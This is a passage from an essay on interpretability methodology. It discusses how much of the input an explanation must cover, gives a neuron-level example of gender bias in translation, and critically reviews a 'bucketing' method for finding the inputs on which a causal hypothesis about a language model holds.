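because an explanation that is right about every query in Q is also right about those in Q′. Dropping queries can therefore add perfect explanations but never remove one. This argument assumes that at least one admissible explanation is right about all of Q. Otherwise, narrowing can break a tie. If one explanation fails only on query 1 and another only on query 2, dropping query 1 makes the first explanation the sole winner, but only by ignoring the evidence against it.

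*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the range of inputs an explanation must cover affects whether a model can be called biased. A model translates a sentence about a doctor into Spanish and uses the masculine "el", although the English doesn't indicate the doctor's gender. One neuron controls this choice. In the imagined training data, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor, so "active for doctors" and "active for men" both describe the neuron perfectly. Under the first description, the model infers gender from profession, which may be an unwanted bias; under the second, the neuron simply expresses the person's gender. If the explanation only has to hold on the training data, both descriptions are true and the question of bias stays open. Testing the neuron on sentences about female doctors or men in other jobs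 could settle it, even if the researcher cares only about the original sentence.

Lee and colleagues conclude that interpretability claims should be predictive, falsifiable and reproducible before anyone uses them to evaluate a model. The bracket networks that switched to the first-symbol shortcut are a reason not to dismiss every explanation that falls short of this standard. The explanation "it counts brackets in strings like those it trained on" could be true of such a network and useful to someone who will use the network only on those strings. Geiger, Harding and Icard's exception would allow a narrow claim like this, and so would *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, provided the researcher states the scope.

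### Searching for the inputs on which a hypothesis holds

Stating the scope is easy for strings of brackets but harder for ordinary text, where a researcher may not know what distinguishes the inputs that fit a hypothesis from those that don't. *Bucketing the Good Apples* proposes a way to find out:

1. Keep only inputs that the model answers correctly, and find a candidate alignment.
2. Link two inputs if swapping the variable between them gives the predicted output in both directions.
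3. Search for large groups, called buckets, in which at least 98 per cent of pairs have a link.
4. Train a classifier to predict which bucket a new input belongs to.

The researchers first tried this on a version of GPT-2 small that they had trained to evaluate "(P and Q) or R". At one place in the network, an alignment for the final answer had an IIA of 0.78. The bucket consisted mostly of inputs for which "P and Q" was false, so the final answer was the same as R. On those inputs, the hypothesis that this place stores the answer and the hypothesis that it stores R make the same correct predictions. Inputs outside the bucket showed that the first hypothesis was too broad. By repeating the procedure on "P and Q", the researchers recovered the full structure of the network's computation.

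They then applied it to Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, an open chat model. Each prompt described ten events, such as John filling a cup with beer, and then asked about one of them. The hypothesis was that the model finds the answer by storing the relevant event's position in the list. Only 24 per cent of pairs were linked. The main bucket contained mostly questions about the first three events and the last one, so the hypothesis holds near the ends of the list and fails in the middle. Earlier researchers had found the same pattern by checking each position separately.

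Choosing inputs because a hypothesis works on them is another kind of fitting, so the hypothesis's score on those inputs is biased upwards. Small buckets can also arise by chance. If 24 per cent of pairs among 1,000 inputs were linked at random, there would be many fully linked groups of six, though almost certainly none of ten. Testing on new inputs that the classifier selects for the bucket is fairer. IIA on these inputs was 90 per cent when the classifier used only the event's position, and 98 per cent when it used sparse autoencoder latents.

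A high score within a bucket can also be trivial. In the third experiment, on the language of a city in Llama-3.1-8B, the held-out IIA was only 14.3 per cent. Bucketing produced groups of English-speaking and Spanish-speaking cities with an IIA of about 98 per cent. But if every city in a bucket is English-speaking, swapping the language should leave the answer as "English", so an intervention that does nothing would score 100 per cent. The researchers rightly conclude that the alignment hasn't isolated language in general. The claim "it works for English-speaking cities" would be nearly empty, even though it states its scope. The bucket of questions about the ends of a list doesn't have this problem, because it contains several positions and swapping them should change the answer.

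One can therefore use bucketing to find the scope of a hypothesis within the kind of data one already has, but it is less useful for unfamiliar data. The researchers tested their classifiers only on new inputs from the same distribution, and a classifier trained on activations may fail on a new source, as other probes do. The method also keeps only inputs that the model answers correctly, so it can't show whether a hypothesis accounts for the model's mistakes. For an unfamiliar input, it may be safer to skip the classifier and swap the variable directly between that input and several members of the bucket, much as in counterfactual simulation.
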